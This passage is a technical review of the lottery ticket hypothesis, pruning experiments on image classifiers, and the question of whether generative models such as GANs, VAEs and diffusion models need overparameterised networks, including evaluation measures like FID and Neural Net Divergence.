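# The lottery ticket hypothesis and whether generative models need oversized networks

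## What counts as an oversized generative model, and how its generalisation is measured

A generative model is a neural network that, after training on a collection of examples such as photographs of faces, produces new examples of the same kind. The successful ones are very large, yet engineers can often delete a large share of their parameters after training with little loss of quality. One proposed explanation, the lottery ticket hypothesis, is that a large network with random starting values contains a small subnetwork that could have reached the same quality if trained alone. If this is true of generative models, it is unclear why anyone has to build the large network first. Testing this requires a definition of "large" and a way to tell whether a model has learned something general or copied its examples.

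A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, which each take a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and apply a simple nonlinear function to it. Training adjusts the weights, which make up nearly all of the network's parameters. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the number of units in each layer (for image networks, the number of filters). Because each weight connects a unit in one layer to a unit in the next, doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the number of weights.

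Pruning removes weights by fixing them at zero. The mask, a list of zeros and ones, records which weights are removed. Sparsity is the share of weights removed, so 80% sparsity leaves 20% of them. The dense network is the original network with all its connections.

### Three kinds of generative model

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that train against each other. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the design. The generator G turns a vector of random numbers z into an image, and the discriminator D takes an image x and outputs the probability that it is real. Training looks for the solution of

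min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average runs over real images and the second over random inputs. Alternating updates to D and G push the value up and down respectively. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)), where p_data and p_g are the densities of real and generated images. Substituting this into the objective leaves, apart from constants, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is zero only when they are identical. D then outputs ½ for every image. The proof assumes unlimited capacity and a discriminator at its optimum before every generator step. Neither holds for real GANs, and Balaji, Sajedi and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Overparameterization in Generative Adversarial Networks*, note that the updates can cycle or diverge.

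A variational autoencoder, or VAE, has no opponent. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, pair an encoder, which maps an image x to a probability distribution q(z|x) over short codes z, with a decoder, which maps a code back to a distribution over images. Training maximises a lower bound on the log-probability that the model assigns to the data:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

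The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises codes that deviate from a fixed prior p(z), usually a standard Gaussian. To let gradients pass through the random choice of code, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the code is μ + σε, with ε drawn from a standard Gaussian. The model generates new images by drawing z from the prior and decoding it.

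A diffusion model learns to remove noise. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which training mixes an image x with Gaussian noise ξ at a chosen noise level t to get x_t = e^(−t) x + √(1 − e^(−2t)) ξ. The network receives x_t and t and predicts ξ, and the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and true noise. After rescaling, the predicted noise gives the score, the direction in which noisy images become more probable fastest. Generation starts from pure noise and uses the score to reverse the noising process. Training is a regression problem, unusual in that each image is reused many times with different noise. One standard diffusion model was trained on each image with about 2,000 different noise samples.

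### Two meanings of "overparameterised"

Balaji and colleagues measure overparameterisation by the number of parameters, which they increase by widening a network's layers while keeping the number of layers fixed. They do not add depth because, they argue, a deeper network belongs to a different class of functions. For the simple GANs in their proofs, they also compute a width above which training provably converges.

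In *Double Descent and Other Interpolation Phenomena in GANs*, Luzi, Dar and Baraniuk (2021) define an overparameterised model as one that can interpolate its training data, meaning fit it exactly. They vary the number of random inputs to the generator rather than its width. Their linear GANs begin to interpolate when the number of random inputs reaches the number of training examples.

A very large network can still fall short of the second definition. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, estimate that to meet it, a classifier needs about as many parameters as it has training examples multiplied by classes. For 4,000 handwritten digits in ten classes that is 40,000 parameters, which a network with a single layer of about fifty hidden units already has. For ImageNet, with about a million photographs in a thousand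 classes, it is a billion, more than many ImageNet networks of the time had.

The gap is wider for diffusion models, because the network has to fit the noise too. Urfin and colleagues trained image networks of between 29,000 and 240 million parameters on small greyscale photographs of faces, with a fixed set of noise samples for each photograph. The networks began to fit their training data exactly when the number of parameters roughly equalled images × noise samples × pixels, though Urfin and colleagues don't expect this formula to hold for every architecture. With 2,048 images, 8 noise samples and 1,024 pixels, the product is about 17 million. With 2,000 noise samples per image, as in ordinary training, it is over four billion. A diffusion model can therefore have thousands of parameters for every training image and still be far from fitting its training data exactly. A claim that overparameterisation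 helps or hurts is hard to interpret without knowing which threshold the model has crossed.

### The U-shaped curve and double descent

Interpolation gets so much attention because of how classifiers behave near it. Textbook statistics predicts that a model's error on new examples follows a U-shaped curve as the model grows. The error first falls, because a larger model can express more of the real pattern, and then rises, because the model starts to fit chance features of its training sample. In this view, the best model size is at the bottom of the curve.

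Belkin and colleagues showed that error often peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model only just fits every training example, and then falls again, typically to below the bottom of the U. They named this double descent. In one experiment, they trained a two-layer network with random, frozen first-layer weights on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. When the network had as many hidden features as there were training images, it had no predictive ability. With many more features, it beat the best of the small models.

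The explanation is that at the threshold essentially only one setting of the weights fits all the data, and the function it produces tends to swing widely between the data points. Past the threshold many settings fit, and training can end at one that produces a smoother function. Belkin and colleagues illustrate this by fitting a curve through ten points. The size of the coefficients, their measure of roughness, is about 695 with 40 random features and about 159 with 4,000. In these small models the fitting procedure explicitly picks the smallest coefficients. They conjectured that ordinary gradient descent on full networks has a similar bias.

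In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found the same shape in modern image classifiers and in transformers trained to translate. They replaced the parameter count with "effective model complexity", the largest number of examples on which a given training procedure reaches roughly zero training error. Longer training raises this number, so a large network of fixed size can pass through the peak as it trains. Wrong training labels sharpened the peak. Clean labels produced only a plateau on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, but still produced a peak on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

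*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces double descent to three decades before it got its modern name and reproduces it in a linear model, so it isn't peculiar to deep networks. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that the effect should vanish if training stops before the model fits its data completely (early stopping), and that this may be why it generally doesn't appear when researchers scale up language models. Double descent is good evidence that an oversized classifier can generalise well, but it doesn't show whether a classifier has to be oversized to do so.

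### Why a perfect fit means something else for a generator

A classifier that fits all its training examples must still give answers for new inputs, and a larger model can be smoother there. A generator that fits its training data perfectly has no such freedom, because its target is a distribution, and the only one a finite training set supplies gives each training image equal probability. Such a generator produces only copies of the training images. Goodfellow and colleagues' ideal point, where generated and real images have the same distribution, is therefore desirable only if "real images" includes all the images there could be, not just those in the training set.

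Luzi and colleagues prove this in a short theorem. If training minimises a proper distance between the generated distribution and a fixed distribution built from the training data, then all models that bring this distance to zero generate that fixed distribution. They are therefore equally far from the true distribution and have the same test error. Once models interpolate, extra size does not change their test error, so there can be no second descent. The fixed distribution can be something other than the raw list of images, such as the Gaussian with the training data's mean and covariance used in their linear GANs. A model that reaches zero distance then reproduces those statistics, including their noise.

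The theorem depends on its premise, and Luzi and colleagues themselves recover double descent in linear GANs by pairing particular random inputs with particular training images, which changes the objective. The exact minimiser of a diffusion model's loss over a finite training set also reproduces the training images, even though that loss is a regression loss. A useful generator of either kind therefore has to fall short of its training objective in a way that produces plausible images between the training images.

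### Fréchet Inception Distance

Nobody can mark a generated face right or wrong against an answer key, so researchers compare whole collections of images. The usual measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced. They feed real and generated images through Inception-v3, an existing network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and keep the activations of a late layer as a description of each image. They then treat each collection of descriptions as a multidimensional Gaussian and compute the distance between the two Gaussians:

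FID = ‖m − m_w‖² + Tr(C + C_w − 2(C C_w)^½)

m and C are the mean and covariance for generated images, m_w and C_w are those for real ones, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score is better, and identical statistics give zero.

Suppose each image has a single feature, with mean 0 and variance 1 in the real data and mean 1 and variance 4 in the generated data. The means contribute (1 − 0)² = 1 to the FID, and the variances contribute 4 + 1 − 2√(4 × 1) = 1. The FID is therefore 2, half of it because the generated images have the wrong mean and half because they vary too much.

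FID can miss a lack of variety. In the same example, suppose the real feature follows a standard Gaussian and a generator produces only the values −1 and +1, equally often. The generator's output has the same mean (0) and variance (1) as the real feature, so its FID is 0, the best possible score. FID does track visible damage well, as Heusel and colleagues showed that it rises steadily when blur, noise or black rectangles are added to real photographs. However, their procedure took the real statistics from the training set, so copying that set is the surest way to get a good score.

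Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020), in *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, compared a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 with a "model" that returns the training images. Even against held-out test images, the copied training set got a better FID (5.63) than the GAN (38.6). On a small-image version of ImageNet, memorising 1,024 training images was enough to beat a well-trained GAN on FID.

If a measure uses only m samples from a model, a list of about m² images drawn from that model will score almost the same as the model itself, because m random draws from so long a list seldom repeat an image. A measure therefore needs very many samples to penalise a model that can produce only a limited set of images. FID usually uses only 50,000 generated images, the size of CIFAR-10's training set.

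### Neural Net Divergence

Gulrajani and colleagues examine Neural Net Divergence as a remedy. This method trains a new network, the critic, from scratch to tell a finished generator's output from real images that were not used to train the generator. The better the critic separates the two, the higher (worse) the score. In their version, the critic trains on 25 million images. If a generator only repeats the same 50,000 pictures, the critic trains on each of them hundreds of times and can learn to recognise them as generated.

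On CIFAR-10 the ranking reversed:

| Measure (lower is better) | Trained GAN | Copied training set |
|---|---|---|
| FID against training images | 38.6 | 0.51 |
| FID against held-out images | 38.6 | 5.63 |
| Neural Net Divergence against training images | 12.8 | 0.00017 |
| Neural Net Divergence against held-out images | 12.9 | 14.7 |

Under both measures, the copier can be detected by the gap between its training and held-out scores, but only Neural Net Divergence also gives it a worse held-out score than the GAN. On small ImageNet, a copier needed more than a million memorised images to beat the GAN on this measure. With a critic a quarter as wide, 32,768 were enough, so how strict the test is depends on the critic's size. Gulrajani and colleagues propose that a model should at least score better than its own training set.

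Neural Net Divergence scores can't be compared across papers, because different implementations give different numbers. The test set is also small next to 25 million generated images, and the critic can overfit to it. Gulrajani and colleagues checked this by scoring 64 GANs against 10,000 held-out images and again against 1.29 million, and the two sets of scores agreed closely. A more serious problem is that the critic closely resembles a GAN's discriminator. A PixelCNN++, which generates images pixel by pixel, scored 16.17 and a VAE scored 18.11, both worse than the copied training set's 14.62, while the GAN scored 12.97. Those two models may really generalise worse than copying the training set, but it seems at least as likely that the critic gives better scores to models trained against a similar network. The measure is therefore safer for comparing GANs of different widths than for comparing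 GANs with other models. Balaji and colleagues use it to compare GANs of different widths, alongside FID on both training and held-out images.

### Three questions about size

"Does a generative model need an oversized network?" runs together three questions that can have different answers for the same model.

One question is whether a small network has any setting of its weights that produces good images. Pruning tests this directly. If a trained GAN keeps its quality after losing 80% of its weights, then a network with the remaining 20% can represent what the dense one did, however hard those weights were to find.

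Another question is whether a smaller network can be trained. A good small network may exist, but gradient descent may not be able to find it from a random start. The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that some small subnetworks train successfully alone. However, the usual way to find such a subnetwork is to train the dense network first and see which weights end up large. That would show that the small network was trainable, but not that anyone could have identified it beforehand. The question is harder for GANs than for classifiers because a GAN's two networks have to stay in balance while both are changing. Extra width might help with that even if the finished generator doesn't need it.

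The last question is whether size itself improves generalisation, meaning the ability to produce new images, once training works. Double descent makes this a natural guess for classifiers, but it is much less certain for generators, because more capacity also brings a model closer to a perfect copy of its training set. Training time also matters, since a large model may not have started copying if training stops early. An experiment that reports only FID can't answer this question, however much FID improves.

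## The original lottery ticket experiments on image classifiers

Pruning can often remove more than 90% of a trained image classifier's weights without harming its accuracy. But when researchers gave the pruned network new random weights and trained it from scratch, it usually did worse than the original. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018; ICLR 2019), Frankle and Carbin found that the pruned network often learns well on its own if each weight starts from the same random value it had in the original network. Later studies of generative models reuse their procedure.

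### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that a dense network with random starting weights contains a subnetwork that, trained alone from those same starting weights, matches the dense network's test accuracy in no more training steps. (A step is one update of the weights, computed from a small batch of images.) Frankle and Carbin call such a subnetwork a winning ticket because its random starting weights happened to have good values.

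The formal version compares two training runs. Let θ₀ be the starting weights of the dense network f(x; θ). During training, the researcher tracks the validation loss, the network's error on images kept out of training. Suppose it reaches its lowest point at step j, when the test accuracy is a. Now take a mask m and train f(x; m ⊙ θ₀), where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The masked weights start at zero and stay there. Suppose this network reaches its lowest validation loss at step j′ with test accuracy a′. The hypothesis is that some mask m exists for which

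j′ ≤ j,  a′ ≥ a  and  ‖m‖₀ ≪ |θ|

Here ‖m‖₀ is the number of ones in the mask, |θ| is the number of weights in the dense network, and ≪ means "much smaller than", with no fixed ratio.

The lottery ticket hypothesis states that a mask producing a winning ticket exists, but it includes no method for finding one. Nobody can try every mask, since a network with 266,000 weights has 2^266,000 of them. Finding a winning ticket therefore confirms the hypothesis for that network, but a failed search does not disprove it.

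### Iterative magnitude pruning

Frankle and Carbin searched with iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Give a dense network random starting weights θ₀ and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network for the full number of steps.
3. Find the remaining weights that are closest to zero, typically the smallest 20%, and fix them at zero.
4. Reset all the other weights to their saved values in θ₀.
5. Return to step 2, and repeat until the network is small enough.

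Suppose a network has five weights that start at 0.3, −0.1, 0.05, −0.4 and 0.2, and that training moves them to 0.9, −0.02, 0.6, −0.5 and 0.1. Removing the two trained weights with the smallest magnitude gives the mask (1, 0, 1, 1, 0). The remaining weights are then reset to their starting values, so the subnetwork starts from 0.3, 0, 0.05, −0.4 and 0. The third weight is kept even though it started closest to zero, because the method removes weights based on their magnitude after training.

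Each round keeps 80% of the remaining weights, so 0.8⁷ ≈ 21.0% are left after 7 rounds and 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 3.5% after 15. The paper's figures for its smallest network are slightly higher, at 21.1% and 3.6%, because Frankle and Carbin pruned the small output layer at half the rate.

Frankle and Carbin also tried carrying the trained weights from one pruning round to the next and resetting them to their initial values only at the end. Resetting after every round kept accuracy high and learning fast down to smaller network sizes.

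One-shot pruning takes less computation than iterative pruning because it trains the dense network once, removes all the unwanted weights together and resets the rest. On the digit-recognition network Lenet, one-shot tickets with between 17.6% and 67.5% of the weights learned faster than the dense network, and those with between about 5% and 95% were more accurate. Iterative tickets learned even faster and were more accurate at small sizes. Pruning 10% or 20% of the weights a round worked clearly better than pruning 40% or more, so removing many weights at once seems to discard some that more gradual pruning would keep.

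### Results on small networks

Lenet has two hidden layers, of 300 and 100 units, and 266,000 weights. Frankle and Carbin trained it on MNIST, a set of 60,000 small images of handwritten digits, for 50,000 steps in every round, and averaged the results of five runs. They measured learning speed by the step at which validation loss was lowest, when early stopping would have ended training.

For several rounds, pruning made the network learn faster. The ticket with 21.1% of the weights reached its early-stopping point 38% sooner than the dense network. Test accuracy peaked when 13.5% of the weights remained, at a little over 0.3 percentage points above the dense network's accuracy. With 3.6% of the weights left (about 9,500), both speed and accuracy were back at the dense network's level, and further pruning made them worse.

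On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, Frankle and Carbin used three networks, Conv-2, Conv-4 and Conv-6, named for their number of convolutional layers (layers that slide small filters across an image). The gains were much larger than on MNIST:

| Network | Weights in dense network | Fewest steps to early stopping, relative to dense (weights left) | Largest gain in test accuracy (weights left) |
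|---|---|---|---|
| Lenet | 266,000 | 62% (21.1%) | 0.3 points (13.5%) |
| Conv-2 | 4.3 million | 29% (8.8%) | 3.4 points (4.6%) |
| Conv-4 | 2.4 million | 29% (9.2%) | 3.5 points (11.1%) |
| Conv-6 | 1.7 million | 40% (15.1%) | 3.3 points (26.4%) |

All three CIFAR-10 networks stayed above their original accuracy until only about 2% of the weights remained. By the end of training, the dense networks and nearly all the tickets fitted their training images perfectly, but the tickets did better on test images. The tickets therefore generalised better and didn't just fit the training data faster.

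The dense networks were not strong classifiers. Conv-2, for example, classified only about 68% of validation images correctly. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, raised the dense networks' accuracy by 2 to 3 points, and pruning then added up to 4.7 points more.

### The control with fresh starting weights

A winning ticket combines a mask with particular starting values for the weights it keeps. To test whether those values matter, Frankle and Carbin kept each mask and drew new random values for the remaining weights, which gives a random ticket. On Lenet, random tickets learned more slowly with every round of pruning. With 21% of the weights left, the winning ticket reached its early-stopping point 2.51 times as fast as the random ticket and was half a percentage point more accurate. Random tickets were already less accurate than the dense network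 at that size, while winning tickets did not fall below it until 2.9% of the weights were left.

The effect depends on the starting value of each weight. The starting values that survive pruning have an unusual distribution, with few close to zero in most layers, but drawing new values from that distribution helped very little. However, winning tickets barely lost accuracy when Frankle and Carbin added random noise half as large as the spread of the starting weights, and they still beat random tickets when the noise was three times that spread.

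Frankle and Carbin found that in Lenet, the weights that end up in the winning ticket move further during training than the others, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the ticket worked because its weights started close to their final values. They suggest that the good starting values put the network where gradient descent can make fast progress. However, they also note that the method favours weights that grow, since it keeps the largest ones, so some of the extra movement may come from the selection.

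The mask has a separate effect, which varies between networks. On Lenet, random tickets did better than random pruning. A likely reason is that MNIST digits sit in the middle of the image, so the mask can drop the nearly useless connections to the edges. On the convolutional networks, random tickets did no better than random pruning.

Recent replications have only partly reproduced the original results. Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds. The dense network classified 84.87% of test images correctly. A subnetwork with 10% of the weights reached 83.72% when trained from its original starting values and 80.92% when trained from fresh ones. The original starting values therefore helped, but at this size the subnetwork was slightly too inaccurate to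 count as a winning ticket.

Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, ran 20 rounds of pruning on three larger architectures, including a small vision transformer. The convolutional network VGG-11 kept the accuracy of the unpruned network until about 10% of its weights remained, while ResNet-18 lost accuracy gradually. The architectures differed in how much they depended on their starting values and how much on the pruning mask.

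### Deeper networks and the learning rate

Frankle and Carbin also tested two networks closer to those used in practice: VGG-19, which has 20 million weights, and a 20-layer version of ResNet-18, which has about 271,000 weights and shortcuts that let signals skip some layers. For these networks, they ranked the weights of all convolutional layers together for pruning, instead of layer by layer. VGG-19's first convolutional layer has 1,728 weights and its last has 2.35 million, so pruning every layer at the same rate would leave the small layers as bottlenecks.

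At the usual learning rate of 0.1 (the learning rate sets how far the weights move in each step), iterative magnitude pruning found no winning tickets in either network. Resetting the weights to their starting values worked no better than drawing new random ones.

At a learning rate of 0.01, subnetworks with their original starting values again beat those with fresh ones, but the lower rate made the networks less accurate. The best ResNet-18 subnetwork reached 89.5%, against 90.5% for the dense network at the higher rate. VGG-19's subnetworks stayed within one percentage point of the dense network's accuracy with as few as 3.5% of the weights, but Frankle and Carbin don't count them as winning tickets because they didn't match it.

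Warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually from zero at the start of training, helped produce winning tickets at higher learning rates. With 10,000 steps of warmup, VGG-19 gave winning tickets at the full rate of 0.1, with as little as 1.5% of its weights. For ResNet-18, warmup allowed a rate of 0.03, at which a ticket with 27.1% of the weights reached 90.5% accuracy. Frankle and Carbin found no setting that gave winning tickets for ResNet-18 at 0.1.

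These failures show that the evidence for the hypothesis came mainly from small networks and gentle training. They don't refute the hypothesis as stated, because another search might find a mask that this one missed. Late rewinding, which resets weights to their values from shortly after training begins, gave better results in large networks. Frankle (2023), in a doctoral thesis also titled *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, concludes that in large-scale settings the trainable subnetworks exist from early in training, less than 5% of the way through.

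The VGG-19 results also show that starting values matter less when a network has many weights to spare. With up to 80% of its weights removed, the pruned network matched the dense one even when it was trained from new random values. At higher sparsity, pruned networks restarted this way did much worse than winning tickets. Frankle and Carbin hypothesise that a heavily overparameterised network can lose many weights and still train from almost any starting values, while a very small network needs lucky ones.

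### Occam's Hill

In most of these experiments, test accuracy rises as pruning begins, levels off and then falls. Frankle and Carbin call this curve an Occam's Hill, a name from earlier work on model complexity. They suggest that the dense network is more complex than the task requires and perhaps overfits, while the most heavily pruned network is too simple. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey of pruning methods, describes the same curve as the normal result of making networks sparse and attributes the early rise to the removal of learned noise.

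If this reading is right, excess size makes networks less accurate, and pruning recovers the lost accuracy. This fits poorly with double descent, in which large networks past the interpolation threshold usually get better as they grow.

Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, tested whether the gains from iterative pruning come from removing weights or from the extra training, since iterative pruning repeats the whole training schedule many times. They trained dense networks for the same number of steps, with the same repeated learning-rate schedule, but removed no weights. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the dense networks matched or beat the best pruned ones. VGG-16 had a test error of 6.0% with this extended training, against 5.9% to 6.4% for five kinds of pruning. The exception was Lenet on MNIST,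 which had 1.5% error after pruning with a reset to the starting weights and 1.8% after extended dense training.

Narrower dense networks trained for the normal time did worse than pruned networks on four of the five tasks, so shrinking a network doesn't by itself produce the gain.

Removing weights did help when some training labels were wrong. Jin and colleagues replaced a share of the labels with random ones, and pruning then did better than extended dense training on 9 of 13 tasks. A network with few weights has trouble fitting the wrong labels but can still learn the pattern in the correct ones.

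Test accuracy can also dip before it rises as more weights are pruned. In *Sparse Double Descent*, He, Xie and colleagues (2022) pruned networks trained with 20% to 80% wrong labels. Test accuracy first fell around the interpolation threshold, then rose above the dense network's, generally peaking at sparsities above 90%, and finally collapsed. The researchers seldom saw this pattern with correct labels. Frankle and Carbin had already seen a dip before the rise with such labels, when they trained Conv-2 and Conv-4 with plain gradient descent instead of their usual optimiser, Adam.

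The rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a large network is too large, at least when the labels are clean, because extra training can usually produce the same gain at full size. The long stretch of pruning over which accuracy doesn't fall is better evidence, because it shows that much smaller networks can represent an equally good classifier. To test whether a ticket's minimum size depends on the size of the dense network, Frankle and Carbin pruned versions of Lenet with narrower and wider layers. In every case, accuracy returned to the dense network's level when between about 9,000 and 15,000 weights remained, so the minimum depended little on how many weights the network had at the start.

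### The conjecture about why large networks train well

The experiments concern which subnetworks exist. Frankle and Carbin also conjecture that, in ordinary training, gradient descent on a dense network finds and trains a well-initialised subnetwork, though they describe this idea as untested. On this view, larger networks are easier to train because they contain more candidate subnetworks.

The number of candidate subnetworks grows much faster than the network. A network with 20 weights contains 4,845 subnetworks of four weights, and one with 40 weights contains 91,390, which gives it about 19 times as many chances of a lucky initialization. If this is why large networks train well, excess size is useful during training even though the finished network doesn't need it.

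The hypothesis could be true even if the conjecture is false, because a dense network may contain a winning ticket that isn't the reason the network learns. The weights outside the ticket also change during training and may help in other ways.

The tests with different sizes of Lenet are consistent with the conjecture but don't prove it. At any given number of remaining weights, tickets from larger starting networks were more accurate. Frankle and Carbin offer two explanations. Larger networks may contain better tickets because they contain more tickets. Or the advantage may come from a pruned large network having more units than a pruned small one with the same number of weights, which lets it form connection patterns that the small one can't. The experiment doesn't show which is right, and direct tests of the conjecture came later. Mathematicians have since proved a different claim, about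 strong lottery tickets, which perform well with untrained weights.

### The cost of finding a ticket

A winning ticket trains faster than the dense network, but finding it takes longer than training the dense network once. Finding the Lenet ticket with 21.1% of the weights takes seven complete training runs, or 350,000 steps, and finding the one with 3.6% takes fifteen runs, or 750,000 steps. Frankle and Carbin say they did not test ImageNet because the search takes so much computation.

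Later rounds could in principle take less computation because their networks are sparser. If the computation per step fell in exact proportion to the number of weights, the seven runs would take 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁶ ≈ 4 times as much computation as one dense run, and fifteen runs would take about 4.8 times as much. Real savings are smaller, because ordinary hardware and software aren't built for networks with zeros scattered through them. Even one-shot pruning needs one full dense run before the ticket's training begins.

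The useful mask depends on information from training on the data, not just on the starting weights. Weights that start small often stay small and get pruned, so Frankle and Carbin tried removing Lenet's smallest weights before any training. The resulting networks did even worse than random tickets.

Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, compared pruning methods on a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, keeping 1.44% of the weights. Iterative pruning with late rewinding took 3,058 epochs (passes through the training data), including the final training of the subnetwork, and reached 80.9% accuracy. Three standard methods that prune before training took about 160 epochs but reached only 63% to 70%.

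Arora and Teuscher's own method trains the dense network briefly, freezes its weights and searches for a mask that keeps the sparse network's outputs similar to the dense network's. It reached 79.0% accuracy in 180 epochs and 80.3% in 320. All these figures are far below the roughly 92% that Jin and colleagues got from dense ResNet-20s with extended training, so none of these subnetworks is a winning ticket in the strict sense. The search now takes much less compute at extreme sparsity, but it still starts with a dense network.

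*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* accepts that the hypothesis holds broadly but concludes that lottery tickets have not become a practical way to train networks. It quotes Frankle as saying in 2023 that he no longer thought people should research them, though he still saw lessons in the original paper for how to do science.

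## Follow-up tests that narrowed the hypothesis

Frankle and Carbin's evidence that a ticket needs its original starting weights came from a comparison with random tickets, mostly on small networks at low learning rates. Other researchers soon repeated the comparison on larger networks at standard learning rates and often found no difference.

### Fresh weights and the learning rate

Engineers usually prune a trained network and then fine-tune it, training the remaining weights a little longer at a low learning rate. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, compared this with training the pruned network from fresh random weights. Some of these networks trained for as many epochs as the dense network, and others trained for longer to make up for the lower computation per epoch.

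Structured pruning removes whole filters and leaves a smaller ordinary network. Training that network from fresh weights did at least as well as fine-tuning it in almost every test. A slimmed ResNet-34 reached 73.0% on ImageNet from fresh weights and 72.6% after fine-tuning. An engineer who sets the number of filters in advance therefore doesn't need to train the large network. The large network is still useful as a search tool for algorithms that choose the layer sizes themselves. One of them cut the 512 filters in a late layer of VGG-16 to about 48. On VGG networks, its architectures needed a fifth as many parameters as uniformly slimmed ones for the same accuracy, but on ResNets and DenseNets the search often gave no improvement.

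Lottery tickets come from unstructured pruning, which removes individual weights. For this kind of pruning, whether fresh weights could match fine-tuning depended on the sparsity and the dataset. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks with up to 80% of their weights removed did about as well with the longer training from fresh weights as with fine-tuning. At 95% sparsity on CIFAR-10, a DenseNet reached 93.4% accuracy from fresh weights and 94.2% after fine-tuning, though a VGG-19 did no worse from fresh weights. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with 60% of its convolutional weights removed reached 74.9% from fresh weights and 76.1% after fine-tuning. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) lists results on both sides and concludes that fine-tuning generally wins, especially on ImageNet.

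Liu and colleagues then tested the lottery ticket claim directly. They pruned networks on CIFAR-10 in one shot and trained each subnetwork from its original starting weights and from fresh ones. They did this at a learning rate of 0.1, the standard for these networks, and at 0.01. With 80% of the weights removed, the test accuracies were:

| Network | Learning rate | Dense network | Original weights | Fresh weights |
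|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.1 | 93.8% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 0.01 | 92.7% | 92.8% | 92.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 93.5% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.01 | 91.1% | 90.9% | 89.7% |

The original weights helped only at the low learning rate, where the dense networks were less accurate. For VGG-16, fresh weights at 0.1 beat the ticket at 0.01 by about a percentage point. *DropNet* (2022), a study of pruning whole units and filters, also found no advantage in the original weights at 0.1. It suggests that this rate is high enough for the network to retrain from its architecture alone. For ResNet-50 at 0.1, fresh weights equalled the original ones only because both fell short of the dense network.

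Sparsity explains much of the remaining disagreement. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) measured the sparsity at which the choice of mask begins to matter. Randomly pruned VGG-16 networks matched the dense network's accuracy until about 17% of the weights remained. Below that, only masks from iterative magnitude pruning worked, down to about 1.2%. Almost any mask therefore works for a VGG network at 80% sparsity (20% of weights remaining), so its success with fresh weights is little evidence about winning tickets. For ResNet-20, random pruning worked only while at least 80% of the weights remained, whereas masks from iterative magnitude pruning worked down to 13.4%.

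### Larger tasks

Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, repeated both sets of experiments on a transformer that translates English into German and on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They gradually pruned each network during training, to between 50% and 98% sparsity, and saved the masks. They then retrained the masked networks from their original starting weights and from new random weights, with up to twice as many steps for the new weights. To allow for chance, they used five masks at each sparsity for the transformer and three for ResNet-50, and trained with each mask several times.

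None of the retrained networks matched the ones pruned during training, and the gap grew with sparsity. Extra training steps narrowed the gap but did not close it. Gale and colleagues think the likely reason is the scale and difficulty of the tasks. But their masks came from a single gradual pruning run, so the experiment did not test whether repeated rounds of pruning would find better masks.

Frankle and colleagues got much the same result when they reset weights to their starting values. In each case below, they chose a very high sparsity at which some form of the procedure does find a subnetwork as accurate as the dense one:

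| Network and learning rate | Dense network | Original weights | Fresh weights | Random pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 98.3% | 98.2% | 97.5% | 96.7% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 91.7% | 88.5% | 88.8% | 88.6% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 88.8% | 89.0% | 84.7% | 85.7% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 93.7% | 90.9% | 91.0% | 89.4% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10, 0.1 with warmup | 93.4% | 93.2% | 90.7% | 90.1% |
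| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1% | 73.7% | 73.4% | 73.1% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 78.1% | 75.7% | 75.5% | 75.2% |

The original weights gave essentially no advantage over fresh weights in the networks that fell short of the dense one, but a large advantage in the others. To explain this difference, Frankle and colleagues examined how much the outcome of training depends on chance.

### Instability analysis

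Even from identical starting weights, two training runs end differently, because each sees the images in a different random order and with different random crops and flips. Instability analysis measures whether this matters:

1. Train a network for k steps (k can be zero).
2. Make two copies and train both to the end, each with its own random order and image changes.
3. Blend the two finished networks, weight by weight, in 30 different proportions from all of one to all of the other.
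4. Measure the error of each blend.

If W₁ and W₂ are the finished weights and E is the error, the instability is

max over α of E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½[E(W₁) + E(W₂)], with α between 0 and 1.

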